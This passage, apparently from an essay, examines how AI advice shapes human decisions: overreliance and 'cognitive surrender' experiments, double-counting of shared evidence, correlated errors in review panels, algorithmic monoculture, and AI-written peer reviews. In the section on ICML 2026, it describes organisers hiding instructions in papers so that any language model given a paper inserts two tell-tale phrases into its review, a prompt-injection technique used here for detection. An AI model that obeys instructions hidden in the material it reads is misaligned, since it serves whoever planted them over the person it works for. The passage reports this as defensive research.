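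These experiments do show overreliance. Without money at stake, people who had no AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people who had it answered 9.2% correctly. So on at least 18 questions in 100, people with the AI gave a wrong answer when they would have been right without it. The scoring may have exaggerated this a little. For the question about what Monica drives, the correct answer was a Toyota Aygo, but the researchers also accepted "a car". The AI named a Fiat 500, so people who guessed vaguely got the point, while those who copied the AI presumably didn't.

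It is hard to call the participants unreasonable for following the advice, because they didn't know it was wrong and could sensibly suppose that a language model knew more about films than they did. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. When they put the questions to three leading commercial models, all three failed on the question about Monica's vehicle but were frequently right on the others.

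The choice of questions also made underreliance almost impossible to observe. When the AI is nearly always wrong, overriding it is nearly always a good decision, even for someone who distrusts all AI. The experiments can't show how often people are misled in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, that might be good, since most of the answers they gave instead would be correct.

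The researchers suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to reply. The threshold may instead have stayed the same while people's confidence rose above it. In the third experiment, the only one that measured confidence, people playing for money rated theirs at 37.7 out of 100 without AI and 73.5 with it. The payment rule made answering worthwhile for anyone who thought they were more likely right than wrong, so answering seems reasonable at 73.5, and the mistake was being that confident. People without AI weren't cautious enough either. When money was at stake, only 42% to 46% of their answers were right, so on average they would have earned more by leaving every question blank.

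### Cognitive surrender

Film trivia is also limited as a test of checking, because people who don't remember a detail can't check the AI's answer without looking elsewhere. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that people can check in their heads. Its three experiments, with 1,372 people, used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents. If an AI gave that answer, anyone could check it by adding ten cents for the ball to $1.10 for the bat, which makes $1.20.

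The researchers secretly varied whether the AI was right. According to Marcoccia and colleagues' summary, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither time pressure nor incentives removed the pattern. This is better evidence of a failure to check than the film questions, because people can check the answers in this task with simple addition.

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add an artificial System 3, which works outside the brain and which they say can support or replace the other two.

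The name implies that people are giving up something they should have kept, but the definition also covers someone who adopts a 98% accurate AI's verdicts with minimal scrutiny, which may be the right thing to do. The behaviour was a mistake in these experiments because the puzzles were easy to check and the AI was often wrong on them. Checking a verdict on a 30-page application would take a reviewer more effort, so the same lack of scrutiny would be easier to excuse.

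The most widely repeated figure from this research is that participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*. Like any agreement rate, this figure means little unless we also know how often they accepted right answers and what they would have answered alone. The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence that the AI misled people.

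### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer may also stop checking because she believes a check has already happened. For example, she leans towards rejecting an application because she finds its budget unrealistic, then sees that the AI recommends rejection too. She learns very little from this agreement if the AI's recommendation is based on the same budget, but it feels like a second opinion.

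Economists call it correlation neglect when people treat two sources as independent even though they share evidence. Suppose the budget alone justifies odds of three to one in favour of rejection, or 75%, and the AI's verdict alone would justify the same odds. If the two were independent, the reviewer could multiply the odds and get nine to one, or 90%. But if the AI's verdict rests entirely on the budget, the odds are still three to one. A reviewer who mistakenly settles on 90% sees much less reason to go back to the file than she would at 75%.

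In that example, double counting only makes her too confident in rejecting the proposal, but it can also reverse a decision. Suppose the written application counts two points against a proposal and her visit to the project counts three points in its favour, so she should accept it by one point. The AI has read only the application, so it recommends rejection with a strength of two points. If she counts those two points against the proposal as well, she rejects it by one point, even though the AI has told her nothing new.

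*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), from a group at MIT, models this mathematically. An early version of the paper gives the example of a doctor who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes the key test results into account. The important quantity is the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. When the overlap is low, even people who ignore the overlap benefit from the AI. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes these people less accurate than they would be alone, but a strong enough one helps. When it is high, it is always best for either the person or the AI to decide alone.

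Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, from the same group, add trust to the model. They write the weight that a person gives the AI's evidence as β, where 1 means no discount. For someone who ignores the overlap completely, a more capable AI can reduce accuracy when

overlap > 1 − β/2

If she gives the AI's evidence full weight, the danger begins when she already has more than half of it. If she gives it only a quarter of its proper weight, the danger begins when she already has more than about 87% of it. Trusting the AI too little, which is normally a fault, therefore gives some protection against double counting. An organisation that trains its staff to trust the AI more could make their decisions worse if they and the AI are reading the same documents.

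MIT's news office covered this paper in November 2026 in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026). The article opens by claiming that even the most capable assistant won't improve people's accuracy if they don't realise it is telling them what they already know. That result is about the model's imaginary decision makers, and the data provide less evidence about double counting by real people.

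Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a set of results from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, so the clearest error in the data was again underreliance. GPT-4o alone did better than people using it. The researchers estimate that better-calibrated trust would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 points for people using GPT-4o and by almost nothing for those using Llama.

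It is uncertain whether these people also double-counted. Estimating that requires cases where people and the AI share a lot of evidence, and the overlap in ChatBench was too small to measure people's awareness of it precisely. The same was probably true of Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers, because the correlation between people's unaided judgements and the AI's was only 0.13 to 0.20 after accounting for whether each statement was true. A foundation reviewer reads the same application as the model, so her overlap with it is likely to be much greater. Her overlap with a colleague who has read the same application and seen the same verdict is likely to be greater still.

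## One model, many reviewers: how shared advice correlates errors

A foundation asks several reviewers to judge the same proposal because their mistakes partly cancel out. Reviewers who have all seen the same AI verdict are more likely to make the same mistakes, which don't cancel out. Whether their decisions get worse overall depends on how accurate the AI is and how readily they follow it.

### Why panels work

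In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a panel's majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows, provided that each member is right more often than not and their errors are independent. For example, five independent reviewers who are each right 75% of the time reach a correct majority in 89.6% of cases, because the panel fails only when at least three of them are wrong on the same case.

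Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) found the same effect among doctors. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, they pooled diagnoses that doctors had made separately for the same online cases. Pooled diagnoses from two doctors were more accurate than one doctor's, and accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine. Groups of non-specialists also outperformed individual specialists.

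If errors are correlated, each extra reviewer adds less. Write n for the number of reviewers and r for their error correlation, which is 0 if one reviewer's mistakes reveal nothing about another's and 1 if they are always wrong together. The effective number of independent reviewers is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When reviewers' errors have correlation r, the share of wrong votes varies from case to case as much as it would on a smaller panel of independent reviewers. The formula gives the size of that smaller panel. Nine reviewers with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. A thousand would be equivalent to just under two, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

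Reviewers' errors are somewhat correlated even without AI, because reviewers find the same cases difficult and often have similar training. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) found that groups whose members started with a stronger common bias performed worse, even after accounting for each member's own bias.

### Five reviewers and one AI

The five reviewers now all receive the same AI advice, which is right 85% of the time. Each adopts the AI's verdict with probability 0.8 and otherwise votes as she would have alone. We also assume that all proposals are equally hard, that the reviewers vote without discussion, that they are as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice, and that their own errors are independent of each other's and of the AI's.

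When the AI is right, each reviewer is right 95% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75), and the majority is right 99.9% of the time. When the AI is wrong, each reviewer is right only 15% of the time (0.2 × 0.75), and the majority 2.7% of the time. Overall, the majority is right in

0.85 × 99.9% + 0.15 × 2.7% ≈ 85.3%

of cases. Each reviewer's average has risen from 75% to 83%, but the panel's has fallen from 89.6% to 85.3%. Five independent reviewers who were each right 83% of the time would have reached 96.3%. The error correlation here is about 0.58, which makes the five worth about 1.5 independent reviewers.

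With the AI, the panel is unanimous 72% of the time, up from 24%, but about 9% of its unanimous verdicts are wrong, up from 0.4%. A foundation that tested its reviewers one at a time would miss this and conclude that the AI was helping, and the increased agreement might reassure it further. A chair who treats five matching votes as five independent opinions is committing an error called correlation neglect.

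Accurate reviewers often disagree when they judge independently. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. They suggest treating unusually low disagreement as a possible sign of dependence, after allowing for easy questions and unequal ability. In the example, independent reviewers with 83% accuracy would be unanimous only 39% of the time, so a unanimity rate of 72% should lead the foundation to suspect dependence.

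### When shared advice helps the panel

The result changes if the reviewers follow the AI less often.

| How often each follows the AI | Each reviewer is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 75% | 89.6% |
| **20%** | 77% | 90.3% |
| **50%** | 80% | 87.8% |
| **80%** | 83% | 85.3% |
| **Always** | 85% | 85.0% |

Individual accuracy rises with each row of the table, but the panel does best when reviewers follow the AI only occasionally. The advice helps the panel as long as each reviewer follows it less than about 31% of the time.

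A much better AI can also make the panel more accurate. If reviewers still follow it 80% of the time, the panel gains once the AI is right more than about 89.5% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the majority is right 95.0% of the time, compared with 89.6% without the AI.

Adding reviewers doesn't always repair the damage. A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) covers panels whose members share some influence, such as the same advice. If the influence never makes members more likely to be wrong than right, a big enough panel still reaches the truth, but it needs more members than it would without the influence. If the influence does make members more likely to be wrong on some cases, the panel will get those cases wrong however many people vote. In the example, this happens when reviewers follow the AI more than one third of the time. Each reviewer is then more likely to be wrong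 than right whenever the AI is wrong, so a panel of any size is only about as accurate as the AI.

Most people probably follow advice less than 80% of the time. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched about 34% of the time when the AI was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Five reviewers who behaved like that would each be right 80% of the time, and as a panel they would be right 92.3% of the time. Reluctance to take advice makes individuals much less accurate, but it would leave this panel more accurate than it would be without AI.

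Even so, a modest influence on individual reviewers can have a large effect on a panel's vote. When the AI at MIT Solve rejected proposals on subjective criteria, reviewers also rejected them in 24% of decisions without AI advice, 44% with black-box advice and 56% with written reasons. If five such reviewers had decided each proposal by majority vote, they would have rejected about 9% without AI advice, 39% with black-box advice and 61% with written reasons. This calculation treats the 17 proposals as equally likely to be rejected, which they surely weren't. But written reasons moved the average rejection rate from just below half to just above it, and a majority vote magnifies changes near half. These figures don't show whether the extra rejections were mistakes.

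### Committees of medical trainees

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested shared advice with people learning to diagnose lung cancer. In the first of its two experiments, 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital attended a workshop and then judged whether 30 chest scans showed cancer. Some had AI help in the workshop, some during the diagnoses, some in both and some in neither. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans. He, Li and colleagues then combined the trainees' answers into simulated committees of three, and calculated how accurate the committees would have been if their members' errors had been independent.

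| When trainees had AI help | One trainee | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| **In the workshop only** | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| **During the diagnoses only** | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| **Both** | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Giving every trainee the same advice during the diagnoses raised the committees' accuracy by 12 percentage points and made the trainees' errors less alike. Correlated errors lowered the committees' accuracy by about five points without AI and about two points with it.

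This differs from the five-reviewer example in two ways. First, the trainees' errors were already correlated, because the researchers had deliberately included hard scans that many of them misread. Correct advice on a hard scan prevents a mistake that committee members would otherwise have shared. Second, the trainees rejected bad advice much more often than the imaginary reviewers did. Those who had AI help only during the diagnoses were correct 77% of the time when the AI was right and 67% of the time when it was wrong. They also saw the AI's estimated probability of cancer, so they may have noticed when its prediction was uncertain.

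Trainees shared fewer mistakes when they had AI during the diagnoses, partly because they made fewer overall, but the overlap also moved closer to the level expected by chance. When a trainee misjudged a scan without AI, an average of 47 of the 83 others in her group misjudged it too, compared with about 27 expected by chance. With AI, the average was 26, compared with 20 expected.

AI help in the workshop alone made individuals somewhat more accurate, but the loss from correlated errors rose from 5.1 points to 6.4. People who have learned from the same model may therefore make the same mistakes it does, even after they stop using it. However, the committees were simulated and the AI made only five mistakes, so a different set of scans could give a different result.

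### Different models, similar mistakes

Five reviewers who use five different models may still get wrong advice on the same cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with results from 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

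Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so models should share more errors than random guessing would produce. The more striking finding is that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may overlap more.

The formula for the effective number of reviewers depends on how often models are wrong on the same cases. We can't use the 60% figure in it, because that figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

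*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated different models' errors are. Nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and when they were unanimous they were wrong 9.1% of the time, much like the five reviewers with shared advice. Models from the same company were only slightly more alike than models from different companies, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

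The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. It did beat the average model, at about 67.5%, which matters because someone choosing a model in advance may not know which is best. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, and many of the pairs were ambiguous, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

### When every organisation uses the same model

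Shared advice can also correlate decisions across organisations. Researchers call reliance on the same algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that all plant one crop and can lose it to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even if the algorithm never fails disastrously and is better than the people it replaces.

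In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or an algorithm, which gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that only one applicant is any good, and each firm's recruiters rank her first 60% of the time. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time and second another 10%. There are so many other applicants that recruiters at different firms almost never mistakenly rank the same person first.

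- If both firms use their recruiters, one of them hires her 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²).
- If both use the algorithm, one of them hires her 80% of the time, when she is in the top two.

Yet each firm has a reason to use the algorithm whatever its rival does. If the rival uses recruiters, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of hiring the good applicant from 42% to 49%. If the rival already uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 39% to 40%. So both firms switch, and each firm's chance falls from 42% to 40%. When the first firm misses the good applicant, a second firm with its own recruiters gets a fresh attempt at finding her, but a second firm using the same list gets the algorithm's second choice.

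Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, some algorithm of this kind exists for any level of human accuracy, though a sufficiently accurate algorithm won't have this effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open the size of the loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

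That work measures the harm to employers, while *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) looks at applicants. It defines outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. To measure this, it divides the rate at which it happens by the rate expected if the decisions were independent, so a value of 1 means no more overlap than chance. If three foundations each reject 70% of applicants independently, about 34% are rejected by all three. If the foundations all follow the same model, that share rises to 70%, and the measure is about 2.

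Human decision-makers can also score above 1, because several foundations rightly reject the same hopeless project or because several employers share a prejudice against the same candidate. Using the measure therefore requires some judgement about which rejections were deserved.

Bommasani and colleagues expected that systems that shared more components would fail the same people more often. Sharing training data generally had that effect. Sharing a large pretrained model sometimes had the opposite effect, as the failures of image classifiers built on one overlapped less than those of classifiers trained from scratch. In both kinds of experiment, the overlap was greater for individuals than for demographic groups, so an audit that compared only groups could miss people whom every system had failed.

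Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate the effect on job applicants. When 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants ranked by a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked at random, about 0.3% would have got none, though the employers would also have interviewed people unsuited to the job.

The results differed when each employer had one job to fill. Employers kept making offers until the jobs were filled, so a shared ranking didn't reduce the number of people hired. Applicants who got offers tended to get several and could choose the job they preferred, so on average they did better when all employers used the same model. Employers did worst with a single randomly chosen model and best when each used a recent one. The recent models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their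 greater accuracy more than made up for this. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper, goes further and expresses doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all.

### Less variety is a different problem

Shared advice can also make people's work more alike when there is no right answer. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), some writers got ideas for a short story from a language model. Readers rated their stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But these stories were also more similar to one another than those written without AI ideas. The experiment used older models, and newer ones may differ.

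Different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. The average similarity between two models' answers was between 71% and 82%.

Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good answers to the same request would normally be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% were more than 80% similar, presumably because they shared a topic and form. Pairs in the original study were that similar two to three times as often, so this baseline doesn't explain the whole effect. But nobody had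 collected people's answers to the same requests, so the data can't show whether models are more alike than people are. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt was enough to make the answers more varied.

A loss of variety matters to a foundation that wants unusual projects, but it isn't evidence of error. Fifty people can compare time to a river without any of them being wrong. When a question does have a right answer, people's answers become less varied as more of them get it right.

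A panel's decisions can improve even when its reviewers' errors become more correlated. With the AI that was right 95% of the time, the error correlation among the five reviewers rose from 0 to about 0.37, but the majority's accuracy also rose by more than five percentage points. To show that shared advice has harmed a panel, researchers have to check the panel's decisions with and without the advice against a reliable answer key.

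### Mixed groups

An AI can also help a panel without advising its members. Suppose the five reviewers vote before seeing any AI verdict, and the foundation uses the AI, which is still right 85% of the time, only to settle three-to-two votes. The final decision would then be right 93.2% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the reviewers alone and 85% for the AI alone. The AI affects only the close votes, where the reviewers are least reliable.

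Some evidence suggests that combining people and AI can produce better results than either alone. In He and colleagues' experiment, committees with AI help in both phases were right 88.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the AI alone and 70.5% for committees without AI. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found that groups of doctors and language models gave the most accurate diagnoses. On creative tasks, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* that mixed groups performed better than groups of only people or only AI agents. Combining different AI systems reproduced only some of the benefit.

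The meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, may seem to conflict with these results, but most of that research concerns one person using one AI. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out that the implications for larger groups depend on the task and on how the members interact. For instance, more AI opinions don't always help. When people in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) got advice from three AIs, their accuracy rose in most cases whether or not the AIs agreed, but a near-even split among five left them uncertain and undermined their decisions.

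The benefit also shrinks as the AI's lead over people grows. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI outscored people by an average of 19 percentage points across a wide range of tests. Combining human and AI answers did better than either alone on questions where the AI was unsure, but the improvement over the AI alone was less than one percentage point. Even reviewers whose errors are fully independent add little to a panel if the AI can already correctly answer almost every question they can.

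## How agreement becomes fixed in an organisation

The calculations for panels treated each reviewer's readiness to follow the AI as fixed, but that readiness can grow when an organisation uses the same system for months. Reviewers have to explain more when they override the AI than when they follow it. Nobody finds out whether a rejected proposal would have succeeded. The organisation may judge the AI by decisions that the AI influenced, and new reviewers may copy colleagues who already follow it.

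Researchers have observed only parts of this chain in working organisations, mostly in scientific peer review. AI now writes or edits many peer reviews, and reviews of the same paper increasingly repeat each other. The effects of the burden of overriding AI, hidden rejections and circular evidence are inferences from incentives, arithmetic and experiments on individuals. The account of how people copy colleagues comes from a simulation.

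### Overriding takes an explanation

A reviewer who agrees with the AI can click and move on, and if the AI is wrong, she can blame the system. If she disagrees, she may have to write a justification, and she alone is responsible if she turns out to be wrong.

Suppose she considers only the consequences for herself. Write q for her estimate of the probability that the AI is wrong, F for what a mistake costs her if she followed the AI, O for what it costs her if she overrode it, and k for the effort of justifying an override. Overriding is in her interest if

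qF > (1 − q)O + k

If F and O are both 20 and she needs no justification, she overrides whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right. If having to justify an override adds a burden of 4, she has to be 60% sure that the AI is wrong. If F also drops to 5, because the system shares the blame when she follows a wrong verdict, she has to be 96% sure. Once F falls below 4, she never has a selfish reason to override.

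Requiring people to give a reason when they override an AI might prevent some errors, because people also override good advice. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, underreliance caused about five times as many errors as overreliance. Organisations can also hold people responsible for following the AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rules of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which make reviewers fully responsible for their reviews whatever AI tools they use.

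### Nobody sees a rejected proposal succeed

Suppose a foundation receives 100 proposals and the AI recommends funding 40. The reviewers fund all 40, plus ten that the AI recommended rejecting.

| | Proposals | Would succeed | Would fail | What the foundation can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI says fund, reviewers fund** | 40 | 28 | 12 | Both outcomes |
| **AI says reject, reviewers fund** | 10 | 6 | 4 | Both outcomes |
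| **AI says reject, reviewers reject** | 50 | 11 | 39 | Only the total of 50 |

The foundation sees that 70% of the AI's choices succeeded but only 60% of the overrides did. It might conclude that overrides do harm and begin to discourage them. The success rate of funded projects would then rise from 68% to 70%, which would seem to justify the change. But the number of correct decisions would fall from 73 to 71, and the number of good proposals rejected would rise from 11 to 17. The reviewers had chosen well, since only 28% of the proposals that the AI wanted to reject would have succeeded, but the foundation cannot see that figure.

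The missing outcomes also tend to make the system stricter. The foundation can raise the threshold after watching a bad project that the AI recommended fail, but when the AI rejects a good project, it sees nothing that would make it lower the threshold. For the same reason, a reviewer who follows a wrongful rejection will probably never learn that it was wrong, so her F is close to zero.

In peer review, authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, so some mistakes come to light. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which two independent committees reached different decisions on roughly 25% of papers. If each paper had a right decision, one committee was wrong every time they disagreed. Peer reviewers therefore made many hidden mistakes before language models arrived,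 and AI could increase or reduce their number.

Outsiders rarely get to study rejected papers. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) notes that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the few venues that publish reviews and scores for both accepted and rejected papers. These records show what the reviewers thought of a paper, but not whether they were right.

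### Judging the AI by decisions it influenced

In the funding example, the AI's recommendation matches the final decision on 90 of the 100 proposals. If the foundation measures accuracy against its own past decisions, the AI appears to be 90% accurate, though it is right on only 71 proposals. A replacement that was right on every proposal would match only 73 of the past decisions, so it would look much worse than the current AI.

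Retraining has the same problem. A new model trained on the foundation's past decisions will mostly learn the old model's recommendations. The foundation could train it on project outcomes instead, but outcomes exist only for the 50 projects the foundation funded, and the old model recommended 40 of those.

Researchers already use peer-review decisions to evaluate AI. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) validates a language model's first-pass score for manuscripts against peer-review outcomes. If AI helped write the reviews behind those outcomes, its influence may explain some of the agreement between the scores and the outcomes.

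In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI-generated reviews of 8,015 ICLR papers. An accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one about 82% of the time, and a higher average AI score about 71% of the time. They see this as a practical drawback of relying on AI reviewers. But the people who made the decisions could see both sets of scores, so the comparison partly measures whose scores they followed and doesn't show which scores were better at identifying good papers.

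### Learning from colleagues

New reviewers learn what is normal by watching their colleagues. If their colleagues accept the AI's verdicts without checking, new reviewers may start to see checking as a waste of time. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) explores this with a computer simulation. In a complex adaptive system, individuals keep adjusting to each other, so the group can end up behaving in a way that nobody intended.

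In each round, 400 simulated people get a task and either solve it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. They then adjust their trust in the AI. People who check find out whether the AI was right, while those who don't get a weaker, over-optimistic signal. The main experiments used a poor AI and hard tasks.

When people only shared their experiences of the AI, their levels of trust became more similar, but average overreliance hardly changed. Biswas then made it more attractive to accept an answer unchecked when more of a person's colleagues had done so in the previous round. As this social influence rose from zero to the highest level tested, the share of decisions in which people checked the AI fell from 29% to 0.2%, and Biswas's index of overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52. The index counts a wrong answer accepted unchecked as 1 and a partly right one as 0.5.

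A simplified version of the model shows how a group could get stuck. The share of people who don't check, u, settles where

u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c)))

Here s is the strength of the social pull, c is the advantage of being careful, and θ is how sharply people respond to such differences. With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the equation has two stable solutions, in which either about 7% or about 93% of people skip the check, depending on where the group started. In the full simulation, where people differ from one another, checking declined smoothly rather than abruptly as the pull got stronger, and groups that started out trusting ended up in the same place as groups that started out wary. Biswas points out that a gradual decline may be harder to notice.

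Biswas didn't fit the model to data from any workplace, and the main result depends on the assumption that seeing unchecked use makes people want to do the same. In the model, this assumption is enough to produce widespread overreliance even if the AI stays the same. The model also suggests that showing people when their colleagues check would help more than making checks easier. But the size of that advantage means little, because Biswas set the influence of visible checking at 1.0 and that of unchecked use at only 0.3.

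### How many reviews AI writes

At conferences, unlike at the foundation in the example, reviewers usually choose their own AI tools instead of receiving a verdict from the organisers. The first difficulty is finding out how many reviewers use them.

Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. They ran a commercial detector, GPTZero, on all the reviews and subtracted the share it wrongly flagged among reviews from before ChatGPT. They consider the estimate a minimum because they didn't correct for AI-assisted reviews that the detector missed. For ICLR 2026, Baumann and colleagues used labels from a different detector, which classified 21% of 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. The two figures don't measure growth, because they come from different detectors and only the first includes reviews that were partly AI-written.

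Three measurements at ICML 2026 show how much the method matters. Some of its reviewers worked under a rule that banned language models altogether.

- Of the reviewers who said in an anonymous survey that they were under the ban, 22.5% admitted using one anyway.
- A detector classified about 48% of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban as AI-generated or mixed.
- The organisers hid instructions in the papers that would make a language model insert two particular phrases into its output. They found both phrases in about 1.5% of reviews written under the ban.

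The hidden phrases almost never lead to a false accusation, but they catch only people who gave the paper to a model and left the phrases in. The survey left out reviewers already caught breaking the rule. The detector may have counted people who wrote their own reviews and had an AI tidy the language, a use the ban also covered.

Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, tested another detector of AI-generated reviews. It flagged at most 0.4% of reviews written before 2023 and all 5,000 AI-generated reviews. It also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that an AI had only polished, so a flag doesn't show that an AI did the judging. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) warns that a detector that looks for fully AI-generated text probably misses many reviews that people wrote with some AI help.

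### Higher scores and repeated criticisms

When Russo Latona and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, the AI-assisted ones scored it 0.14 points higher on average on a ten-point scale. They also compared papers on similar topics whose other reviews had identical scores. Those with one AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those with none, and the difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers.

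The reviewers chose whether to use AI, so AI may not have caused the higher scores. Busy or less confident reviewers may be both more likely to use AI and more generous. AI use was associated with more acceptances here, whereas a deliberately strict AI at MIT Solve made reviewers reject more.

AI-generated reviews also resemble each other more than human-written ones do. Baumann and colleagues compared reviews numerically, as Jiang and colleagues did with models' answers. They found a small difference in real ICLR reviews and a much larger one when they had AI systems review 60 papers. Similar wording could account for part of the difference, however, and reviewers who write alike may still notice different problems.

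Gusev addresses the question more directly by counting criticisms. A language model listed the problems each review raised and matched those that were the same. If one review raises eight problems, another raises five and they share one, their overlap is 20%. Average overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0% in the 2026 round to 21.3% in the 2027 round. A third review added 6.12 new problems to the first two in 2026 but only 5.46 in 2027, about 11% fewer.

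Some of this rise is linked to AI. In those two years, pairs of reviews that the detector flagged overlapped by 4.5 points more than pairs of unflagged reviews of the same paper. Style explains little of that gap, because human reviews overlapped by only 0.9 points more after an AI rewrote them from an outline. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. The cause could be AI use that left no trace in the text, or something unrelated to AI.

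Gusev doesn't claim that AI caused the change. A language model did the counting, and only the first of its two steps was checked against human labels. More overlap doesn't necessarily mean more errors, but authors may not hear about other flaws that a more independent reader would have found.

### Two trials in real conferences

Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which AI commented on the reviews rather than the papers. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked a random half of nearly 45,000 reviews for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, it sent her private suggestions, which she could ignore.

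Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. The sample included only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions, so it shows that the suggestions were good, but the average benefit across all reviews was smaller. Authors also wrote 6% longer replies. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers whose reviewers could get suggestions and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

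The reviewer had made up her mind before the suggestions arrived, and they contained no verdict for her to follow. This kind of AI help seems to improve reviews with little risk of the deference described earlier.

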